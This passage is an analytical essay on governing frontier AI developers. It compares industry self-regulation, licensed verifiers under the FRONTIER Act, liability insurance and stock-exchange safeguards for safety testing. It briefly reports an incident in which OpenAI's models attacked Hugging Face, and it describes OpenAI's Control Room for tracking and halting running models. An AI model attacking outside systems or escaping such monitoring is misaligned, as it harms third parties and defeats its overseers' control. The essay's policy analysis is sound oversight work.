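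Without the government, the authority would resemble FINRA mainly in being private and paid for by the industry. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes what FINRA has besides:

- **Compulsory membership.** Every American brokerage firm has to belong, and there are more than 3,000 of them.
- **Legal powers.** FINRA can fine a firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it or bar it from the business for good.
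- **A supervisor.** The SEC approves FINRA's rules, requires a majority of its directors to be independent of the industry, and hears appeals against its decisions.

A developer that left the Standards Authority, or never joined, could go on selling its models, whereas a broker expelled from FINRA loses its business. Some developers may stay out, since Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against such a body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Members that accepted strict tests would then have to compete with a large company that had not, and that pressure has already led developers to weaken their frameworks.

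Antitrust law could also be an obstacle. FINRA can set common rules for competing firms because Congress gave it that role. Three rivals that agree among themselves to delay their products have no such protection, even if their reasons are good, so coordinating a slowdown may be the hardest part of Hassabis's proposal to carry out privately.

Having the authority certify auditors would still improve on the present arrangement in one respect, because a single developer could no longer hire whomever it liked and call the result independent. But the developers would decide together which auditors qualify, and all of them would gain from auditors who do not delay releases.

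### Would a supervisor make it work?

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, thinks Congress should create a federal agency to supervise an industry-run SRO. Unlike in the voluntary version, every developer above a certain size would have to join. The size test could combine computing power, revenue and research spending. The agency could build on the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. Thomas wrote in April 2026 that every major American frontier developer except xAI belonged to it.

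Each member would have a board seat, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Developers could lend their safety researchers to the committees that write the technical rules. Rule changes would go through public comment and agency approval, much as a stock exchange's do, but small ones, such as an updated test, could take effect at once.

In his example, a developer's new model scores above the SRO's limit on a test of biological risk, so the developer must run a further set of tests and submit the results before release. If it releases the model without doing so, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the company. If the SRO does nothing, the agency can go to court itself.

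Thomas's main argument is that a developer that spends more time on safety releases its models later and loses customers, so each company cuts safety work that it might prefer to keep if its competitors kept theirs. Making the same rules compulsory for all of them would remove that disadvantage. He overstates the effect of competition when he writes that it left Anthropic no choice but to abandon its promise to pause, because Karnofsky gave a second reason that had nothing to do with rivals. Compulsory rules would also bind only the developers that American law can reach, so if Chinese developers released similar models under looser rules, American companies would still press for weaker rules.

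He also argues that insiders know things about AI that a government cannot easily learn, partly because public agencies struggle to match the industry's pay and hiring. This is the hardest part of his case to reconcile with the rest, because an agency that cannot hire people who understand the models will also struggle to notice when the SRO has set a test that every member can pass. In DeMarzo and colleagues' theory, a self-regulator enforces more only if the government could credibly do the job itself. The supervising agency would therefore need a technical staff good enough to run some tests of its own, though much smaller than if it did all the work itself.

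Thomas admits that the small number of members is another difficulty. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, none of which could easily control it. An AI SRO might have a dozen members, each with great wealth and political influence. If all twelve had a board seat, outvoting them would take thirteen independent directors. Thomas suggests strong independent representation, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He adds that a dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands of brokers.

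Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to his largest competitors writing them. Some months earlier, Thomas had considered the risk that companies would write rules to protect themselves. He argued that the cost of compliance would not keep anyone out, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars, and that newcomers could object during the public comment period. His argument addresses the cost of the rules better than their content. For example, a rule that a developer must always be able to shut down its model would sound sensible but would also forbid publishing the weights, which is how some smaller companies compete with OpenAI.

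Thomas expects an SRO to keep up with the technology because it can change its rules in months, but an SRO may not use that power. The NYSE took six years to adopt one simple change to its surveillance. He sees such failures as an advantage because a new SRO could learn from them. Some lessons would be easy to write into the law, such as a limit on how the SRO spends the fines it collects, but others depend on the supervisor staying alert for decades.

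### Licensed verifiers

Another set of proposals keeps the companies out of standard-setting bodies and relies on competing *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). These are private bodies that a government licenses to certify or audit AI developers. The government says what outcomes it wants, and the IVOs work out how to test for them. According to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", Dean Ball proposed a version called "private governance", and the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

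The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. It would apply the IVO requirement only to "very large" developers, using thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. These developers would have to undergo an assessment at least every six months and show the IVO unredacted material, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. An IVO would have to prove that it is technically competent and independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and would lose it if it stopped being independent or misrepresented something important.

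Under the bill, IVOs would judge whether a developer's framework, if followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, as King of the Foundation for American Innovation explains. This goes further than checking that developers keep their own promises, and it would catch a company with an empty framework. King likes the bill because it puts no detailed technical standards into law, so the tests can change as the models do. But this flexibility leaves a great deal to the IVO's judgement of what is "adequate", and a developer will naturally prefer an IVO that is easy to satisfy.

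Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal attorney general or participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $13.7 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a single violation would be about 7% of its daily revenue. That would hurt, but a company might accept it for a few weeks to release an important model before a rival. The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (BillTrack50).

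LawAI objects that developers would usually select and pay their IVOs under all of these schemes. An IVO that gives a client a failing assessment may lose that client. The risk of losing its licence discourages leniency, but how strongly depends on how many clients it has.

Suppose an IVO has several clients that each pay the same fee. If it fails one of them, it loses that client's fee. If it passes a client that deserves to fail, it keeps the fee unless the government finds out and takes away its licence, in which case it loses all its fees. Honesty then pays better only if the chance of discovery is at least one divided by the number of clients:

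| Clients | Chance of discovery needed to keep the IVO honest |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |

This leaves out fines, reputation and conscience, all of which would help. But very few companies will exceed the bill's thresholds, and if several IVOs share those companies, each will have only one or two as clients. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but an IVO with two would lose half its income. Licensing therefore works worst in the smallest markets, unless the government repeats many of the assessments or someone other than the developer assigns the IVO.

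One of Thomas's criticisms is that repeating the assessments is expensive. To check an IVO's verdict, the government has to develop and run its own tests, so two sets of experts do the same work. He would rather have one SRO audit the developers directly, or have it tell auditors which procedures to follow, because it is easier to verify that an auditor followed a procedure than that it reached the right answer. But procedures are also easier to satisfy without achieving anything.

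Defenders of the bill can reply that its independence requirement addresses LawAI's worry, since it would probably rule out an IVO whose parent company had a partnership with a developer. A licence seems less likely to make an IVO independent of the fee it earns from the developer it is assessing. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would also have shielded IVOs from liability, according to IAPP. Such a shield keeps lawsuits over a risk nobody understood from driving honest evaluators out of business, but it also removes one of the reasons to be careful.

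In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, written for accountants, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An IVO that visits every six months has to reconstruct what happened between visits. If the developer kept only its final test results, the IVO could not discover that the first four versions of a test had produced worse results.

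Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change how companies behave. She wants developers to have a duty to fix what the testers find. The FRONTIER Act would set timelines for what happens after each assessment. This might reveal whether companies act on the findings, which the Belfer Center's researchers could seldom establish.

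The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject. OpenAI supports the bill, as does Fathom, which says it takes no corporate donations. OpenAI may sincerely want outside checks. But the bill would also override state laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so a company might reasonably support it to face one federal rule instead of several state ones. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. If the bill passed before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin, and a developer too small for the federal assessments could escape compulsory audits.

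Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which leaked in October 2026. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The state versions of the IVO idea are voluntary. California's SB 813, which failed this year, would have protected a developer from certain lawsuits if it met the standards of an accredited private organisation. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates will help a company in court without protecting it completely. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that expects to fail can choose not to apply, and one that does apply has a new reason to look for a lenient examiner, since a certificate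 is worth money in a lawsuit. Because Connecticut's certificates give only partial protection, a court there can still question one that was issued carelessly. Thomas objected to SB 813 mainly because a voluntary scheme cannot stop companies from competing by cutting safety, and because the bill gave developers no direct part in writing the standards, although excluding developers is an advantage if the concern is conflicts of interest.

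### Could insurers do the checking?

LawAI would replace hired verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. A developer would have to buy cover for the harm its models might cause, and the insurer would assess the risk before setting a price. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, as it does an IVO, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money.

Suppose an insurance policy covers up to $1 billion of harm. A careless developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a claim for the full amount, and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. The average yearly cost of claims is $20 million for the first and $5 million for the second. An insurer that mistakes a careless developer for a careful one and charges $5 million a year will lose an average of $15 million a year, so it has a reason to examine the company closely. The developer can save up to $15 million a year by improving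 its safeguards. An IVO that made the same mistake would still collect its fee and might face no consequences.

The incentive is much weaker for the disasters that worry people most. Suppose a safeguard costing $10 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. On average it would prevent $50 million of harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But the insurer would pay at most $1 billion of the loss, so the safeguard would save it only $500,000 a year. The insurer would not offer a discount large enough to persuade the developer to pay for the safeguard.

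Thomas raised this problem when discussing nuclear power, which people sometimes cite as an industry that insurers keep safe. Private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and the government provides further cover because insurers struggle to insure catastrophes. The industry also has a public regulator, and it set up its own self-regulatory body after regulation and insurance both failed to prevent the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

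Insurers also need to know how likely a claim is. They can price car insurance because millions of drivers have accidents every year, but nobody has comparable records for frontier AI, and a new model may make the old records useless. Cyber insurers had similar difficulties. According to Thomas, they failed for decades to make their customers more secure, and succeeded recently by insisting on familiar precautions such as installing updates promptly. That experience suggests insurers could force a careless AI developer to adopt basic measures, such as monitoring a model during a hacking test, but it gives less reason to expect them to work out what the most careful developer should do next.

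Liability law also limits insurers' oversight, because an insurer has a financial interest only in harm its customer might have to pay for. No court has yet held that an AI company must warn the police about a dangerous user, so before the Tumbler Ridge shooting an insurer would have had little financial reason to question OpenAI's standard for referring users to the police. If the families win their cases, insurers will have a financial reason to question such standards.

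## Which exchange safeguards would work at an AI developer?

Most exchange reforms changed who hires, pays and can overrule the people who do the policing. Few would work unchanged at an AI developer. The reforms also relied on a regulator that could punish exchanges for lax policing, and American AI developers mostly have no such regulator.

### How developers differ from exchanges

Trading rules define most violations fairly well. An NYSE specialist who traded ahead of his customers had broken a rule, and the SEC could calculate how much those customers lost. Safety thresholds are easier to dispute. METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence about automated research but gave different descriptions of how close Anthropic was to its threshold. So a developer's safety staff have to decide what the rules mean as well as apply them, and whoever controls the staff can influence that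 decision.

Trades also leave records that outsiders can check. If an exchange deleted a trade from its files, the buyer and the seller would still have records of it. But when a developer tests its own model, people outside the company may never know that the test took place.

An exchange answers to a regulator with legal power over it, while an American AI developer answers mainly to its own board and to a few new state laws. Suspension would also be a less credible threat to AI developers, because the United States has thousands of brokerage firms but perhaps a dozen frontier developers. Expelling one broker hardly affects the market, but suspending a leading AI model would disrupt every business that depends on it, so a regulator would hesitate to do it.

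Finally, money can't repair some of the harm from AI. The customers whom the NYSE's specialists cheated could in principle get their money back, but nobody can compensate the people who died at Tumbler Ridge, and a developer that has published a dangerous model's weights can't retrieve them. Penalties after the event therefore do less good at AI developers than at exchanges.

An AI developer is more like an exchange when it enforces its rules against misuse than when it evaluates the safety of its models. It has a set of written rules, millions of accounts, and conversations on file, much as an exchange has rules, members and trades. Exchange safeguards should therefore work better for the staff who enforce the rules than for those who test models.

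The judgements in the table below are inferences from the exchanges' record. No developer has tried most of these arrangements long enough to measure the results.

| Safeguard | What it relied on at exchanges | Does that hold at AI developers? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unit | Management could not easily reorganise it | No | Transfers almost as it is for misuse enforcement, needs changing for safety tests |
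| Independent directors over its head | Good information, and a regulator behind them | Only partly | Needs changing |
| Protected budget | Money buys what enforcers need | Partly, since testers also need computing power | Needs changing |
| Pay not tied to releases | Somebody outside the business oversees pay | Rarely, and many staff own shares | Transfers if it also covers shares |
| Limits on affiliates | The affiliate is a separate firm | No, the developer itself is the user | Equal treatment fails; limits by purpose could work |
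| Records open to inspection | Other parties hold matching records | No | Needs changing |
| Outside contractor | Legal backing and other sources of income | Mostly no | Fails if the developer can end the contract |
| Supervisor that can punish | Legal powers and expert staff | Partly in Europe, hardly in the US | Transfers, but must be able to act before harm occurs |

### A unit that management cannot rearrange

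The NASD and later the NYSE put their enforcement staff in separate subsidiaries with their own boards. An exchange needs the SEC's approval to change its rules, so it could not easily abolish such a unit without anyone noticing.

It became hard to tell whether OpenAI still had a comparable team. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that in both accounts senior staff in existing teams were responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overview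 of all the risks, though OpenAI could answer that Jain has one.

The new arrangement may be better or worse than the old one, but management seems to have been free to make the change, and the public learned of it from a newspaper. To make its safety unit as secure as an exchange's regulatory unit, a developer would have to give it a written charter that only independent directors could alter, and publish any changes.

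The exchange design needs little else to work for misuse enforcement. A separate unit could decide on bans, appeals and referrals to the police under published rules. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled the company's reviewers before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If that is true, such a unit could have called the police anyway.

### Would separation cut evaluators off from what they need to know?

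The strongest argument for keeping safety testers close to the business is that they learn from the people who build the models. An engineer may mention over lunch that a model behaves oddly when it runs out of time, without anyone writing it down. Testers in a separate company might not hear about it until after the model is released.

Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, make a similar case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that safety staff see risks before anyone else and need close, trusting contact with colleagues and outside experts. Two of the three worked on the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was METR's technical contact.

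Their argument is a good reason to keep testers in the same building as the engineers, but not to let the managers who want to release a model control the testers' careers. A tester can sit beside the engineers, read their messages and attend their meetings while somebody else sets her pay and decides whether to keep her. The exchange cases also suggest that closeness doesn't guarantee knowledge. The CBOE's investigators worked inside the exchange but didn't understand the rule they were enforcing.

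People dislike delaying their friends' work, so changing who evaluators report to doesn't remove the pressure that comes from being close to the product team. A developer could reduce this pressure by having a second group, with less contact with that team, review the most important verdicts. The second group would be freer to say no and could still draw on the first group's knowledge.

### A budget in computing power

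Extra money helped the exchanges by paying for what enforcers needed, mainly people and software. At an AI developer, testers also need computing power, access to the newest model and time to test before release. Management can withhold any of these without cutting the testers' salaries.

Suppose a safety team has $50,000 for test runs that cost $5 each, enough for 10,000 runs. The next model reasons for longer, so each run costs $50 and the same budget covers only 1,000. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 3,000 runs on average, the team's chance of seeing it at least once falls from 96% to 28%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a budget fixed in dollars can buy less testing when a new model costs more to run.

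A better rule would reserve a share of the company's computing power for safety tests and give testers a minimum number of days with the final model. Independent directors could approve and publish both figures. Outsiders can't yet see such figures for Anthropic, which dropped METR's planned check of how it divided its computing power.

### Pay and shares

From 2003, outside directors oversaw the pay of the NYSE's regulators. A developer could copy this directly and forbid any bonus that depends on a release date. But many employees of AI companies own shares, and a rule about bonuses would not remove that financial interest.

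A head of safety who owns $10 million of her company's shares loses $200,000 if delaying a model lowers the share price by 2%, so she has a financial reason to approve it even if nobody offers her a bonus. The shares also give her a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but a much weaker reason to prevent harm to outsiders that the company will never have to pay for.

A listed company such as Anthropic could let its senior safety staff exchange their shares for a fund that holds many companies. This is harder at a private company, whose shares have no daily market price. Paying safety staff less instead would be a mistake, because the best of them could then earn far more by building models.

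Rewarding accuracy is another possibility, as in Gujarat, but someone outside the company would have to measure it. Pipeline's bonus for good prices failed because it used Pipeline's own flawed measure.

### Directors who can say no

Independent directors can protect a safety chief only if they hold real power themselves. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. But it suggests that directors can have a legal power they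 are unable to use in practice. No regulator backed OpenAI's board, and the company depended on employees who wanted Altman back.

Stopping a single release is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so directors might find it easier. OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up different bodies that could stop a release, at least indirectly.

#### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, controls it, and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. The agreement is stronger than a promise in a safety framework because OpenAI made it with a public official who was reviewing its restructuring and might object if the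 company broke it.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became a foundation director in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. But many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's 26% stake raises the same problem, because halting a release could reduce what the foundation has to spend on its mission.

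Altman or someone he designates, not the committee, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses it and recommends safeguards. The committee has to step in to change the result, so if it learns of a problem late or cannot agree, the release goes ahead. If the riskiest models needed the committee's approval, its doubt or silence would delay the release instead.

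In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in that decision. The clearest known example of its work is overseeing the review of the Hugging Face incident. Aprill notes that companies like OpenAI are required to disclose little about how they govern themselves. Outsiders could begin to judge the committee if it published how often it met, what it asked for and whether it had changed a release.

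#### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors (four of seven), according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. The filing also states that the trust's shares have no economic value and that the trustees hold no equity in Anthropic. The trust therefore meets a stricter standard on pay than most exchange boards did.

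In late October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Anthropic (2026) had announced Cuéllar's appointment only that January.

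Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company while he was a trustee. But a trustee who may want a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if he owns no shares. A two-year waiting period, like those proposed for people who move between auditors and developers, would be a simple way to address this.

The trust could also lose its majority. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat of its four and send the decision to an employee vote. The same applies if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. If the employees chose someone else, the trust would have picked only three of the seven directors. Employees might well choose a cautious director, but those who own shares have a financial interest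 in releases.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic is one because of the trust's power over its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put her on the committee. The trust is meant to keep directors independent of commercial pressure, but its power over the board has released the company from a rule with a similar purpose.

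Vacancies weaken the trust further. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the board still had a vacancy at the end of October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which was written before the share sale, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break a tie under the company's charter at the time. So for several months, the trust's directors could not outvote the others even if all three voted together.

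The trust's exact powers over a particular model are unclear. loops found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's scaling policy calls for the trust's approval of big advances in capability. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate for release decisions to go to the board. If the approval requirement appears only in a policy the company writes for itself, it is weaker than OpenAI's agreement with California.

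The trust has used its power to appoint directors. It also writes a closing commentary for the company's annual report on its public mission, starting with Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). It does not seem to have publicly opposed a release. That could mean the managers were careful, the trust persuaded them in private, or it did not try. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors: Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

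Frazier calls choosing five people for such a task "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. India reduced this kind of risk by letting its securities regulator appoint a quarter of each exchange's board. A developer could let a public agency fill one or two seats. The agency might also choose badly, but the company would not be choosing its own overseers.

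#### Google DeepMind's internal review

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. In 2025 it described a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its head of responsibility, Helen King. It also described a council on the safety of very advanced AI, led by its co-founder Shane Legg. Their members know the models well and can act quickly. But they work for the company whose releases they review, as the NYSE's regulators worked for the exchange before 2003, and no outsider is known to have the power to overrule the company if it rejects their advice. Google has not published a case in which either council stopped a release. Because Google earns most of its money from advertising, it depends less on any single model than OpenAI or Anthropic does, though it still faces competition.

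### What protects staff who raise a concern?

The NYSE's internal auditors could report problems but could not get them fixed. A reporting channel is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on the report and employees can use it without losing their jobs.

Anthropic has described three channels for its employees: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for concerns and suggestions, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its scaling policy. The company promises confidentiality so that staff can speak without fear of retaliation. It has published little about how often staff use these channels or what came of their reports.

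Anonymity is weak protection in a small team. If only four engineers know that somebody switched off a monitor, an anonymous report leaves their manager with four suspects. Protection against dismissal matters more, and California's law on frontier developers provides some. That protection is most useful when employees can complain to someone outside management, since an employee who reports her manager to his colleagues is relying on their goodwill.

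The dismissals at OpenAI show how difficult these cases can be. The company said that the three researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). News reports said the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak and colleagues reply that they stayed within their jobs and the norms of the time, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules on outside contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account that she was allowed to use for recruiting, and reported it within minutes.

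The public cannot tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish. But an independent reviewer could examine which written rules applied at the time and how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information. The SEC detected the NASD's bias through this kind of comparison.

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, after they had lost their jobs. A developer could instead require such a committee to approve the dismissal of any senior safety employee beforehand. If OpenAI's reasons were good, the committee's agreement would have made them much more believable. Approval would cause some delay, but the company could suspend the person's access while the committee decided.

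The three also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules make real misconduct easier to prove. Without them, staff who don't know what is allowed may stop talking to evaluators altogether, which is a particular risk while OpenAI is admitting evaluators who need its employees' help to understand what they find.

### Records that the developer cannot rewrite

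A safety test has no buyer or seller who keeps a copy of the results, so a developer needs another way to prove that it has not changed or discarded them. One method uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash. The developer could send an outside body the hash of each day's test records and keep the records themselves private. An inspector could later recompute the hashes to see whether anyone had altered a file.

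This would not reveal a test that the developer never recorded. To find one, an auditor needs a list of everything the company's models did. OpenAI may already have much of what is needed. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research task in which a model is running, including evaluations and parts of training. The company built the system to stop models quickly, but it could also help an auditor. If the system listed 12 runs of a biological weapons test and the safety report described one, the auditor could ask what happened in the other 11. They might have failed because of broken software, or they might be the runs with the worst results.

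Staff could still disguise an evaluation as ordinary research, so the auditor would have to open a random sample of tasks and check their labels. This would take more effort than checking trades, but much less than repeating every test.

Such records would also help to enforce limits on internal use. A developer cannot bar itself from using its own models the way an exchange can bar an affiliate from its market, so the nearest substitute is to restrict the purposes for which the models are used internally. Enforcing those restrictions requires knowing who ran which model and why.

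Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but after the most serious alerts, staff have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The human decision is therefore likely to be the slowest part of stopping a model, so the safeguard still depends on who makes that decision and what they stand to lose.

### Contractors and supervisors

The NYSE could end its contract with FINRA, and eventually did. FINRA could do without the contract because it had thousands of member firms and duties assigned by the SEC. An AI evaluator has only a handful of companies to examine and no legal right to enter any of them. If the developer can end the arrangement at will, hiring a contractor adds expertise but little independence. The exchange design could work if a public body appoints the evaluator and must approve its removal.

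The other safeguards also need someone who can punish a company for ignoring them. The SEC, which had this role over the NYSE, missed the specialists' abuses for years, but it could demand the exchange's records, publish its findings and order changes. The EU has given the European Commission comparable powers over AI developers, while American states have begun with much weaker ones.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the power to impose one. Suppose a developer earns an extra $500 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model three months early, and a supervisor has a one-in-four chance of discovering this. Under Reiffen and Robe's condition, the penalty would have to be at least $2 billion to deter the developer. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which by itself would not deter this company even if discovery were certain, though lawsuits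 and damage to its reputation would add to the cost.

A supervisor also needs penalties of varying severity, which stock exchanges lack when they deal with listed companies. An AI supervisor that could only write a letter or shut down a model used by millions of people would often hesitate to act. It could act sooner if it could also order more tests, restrict a company's internal use of a model, or make the company pay for an outside monitor.

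To prevent irreversible harms, a supervisor of AI developers would have to use some of these powers before anything had gone wrong, on evidence that the developer would dispute. The SEC seldom had to do this with trading abuses, because it could usually wait for records of what the traders had done. An AI supervisor would sometimes delay a safe model, and it could never prove that a delay had prevented anything.
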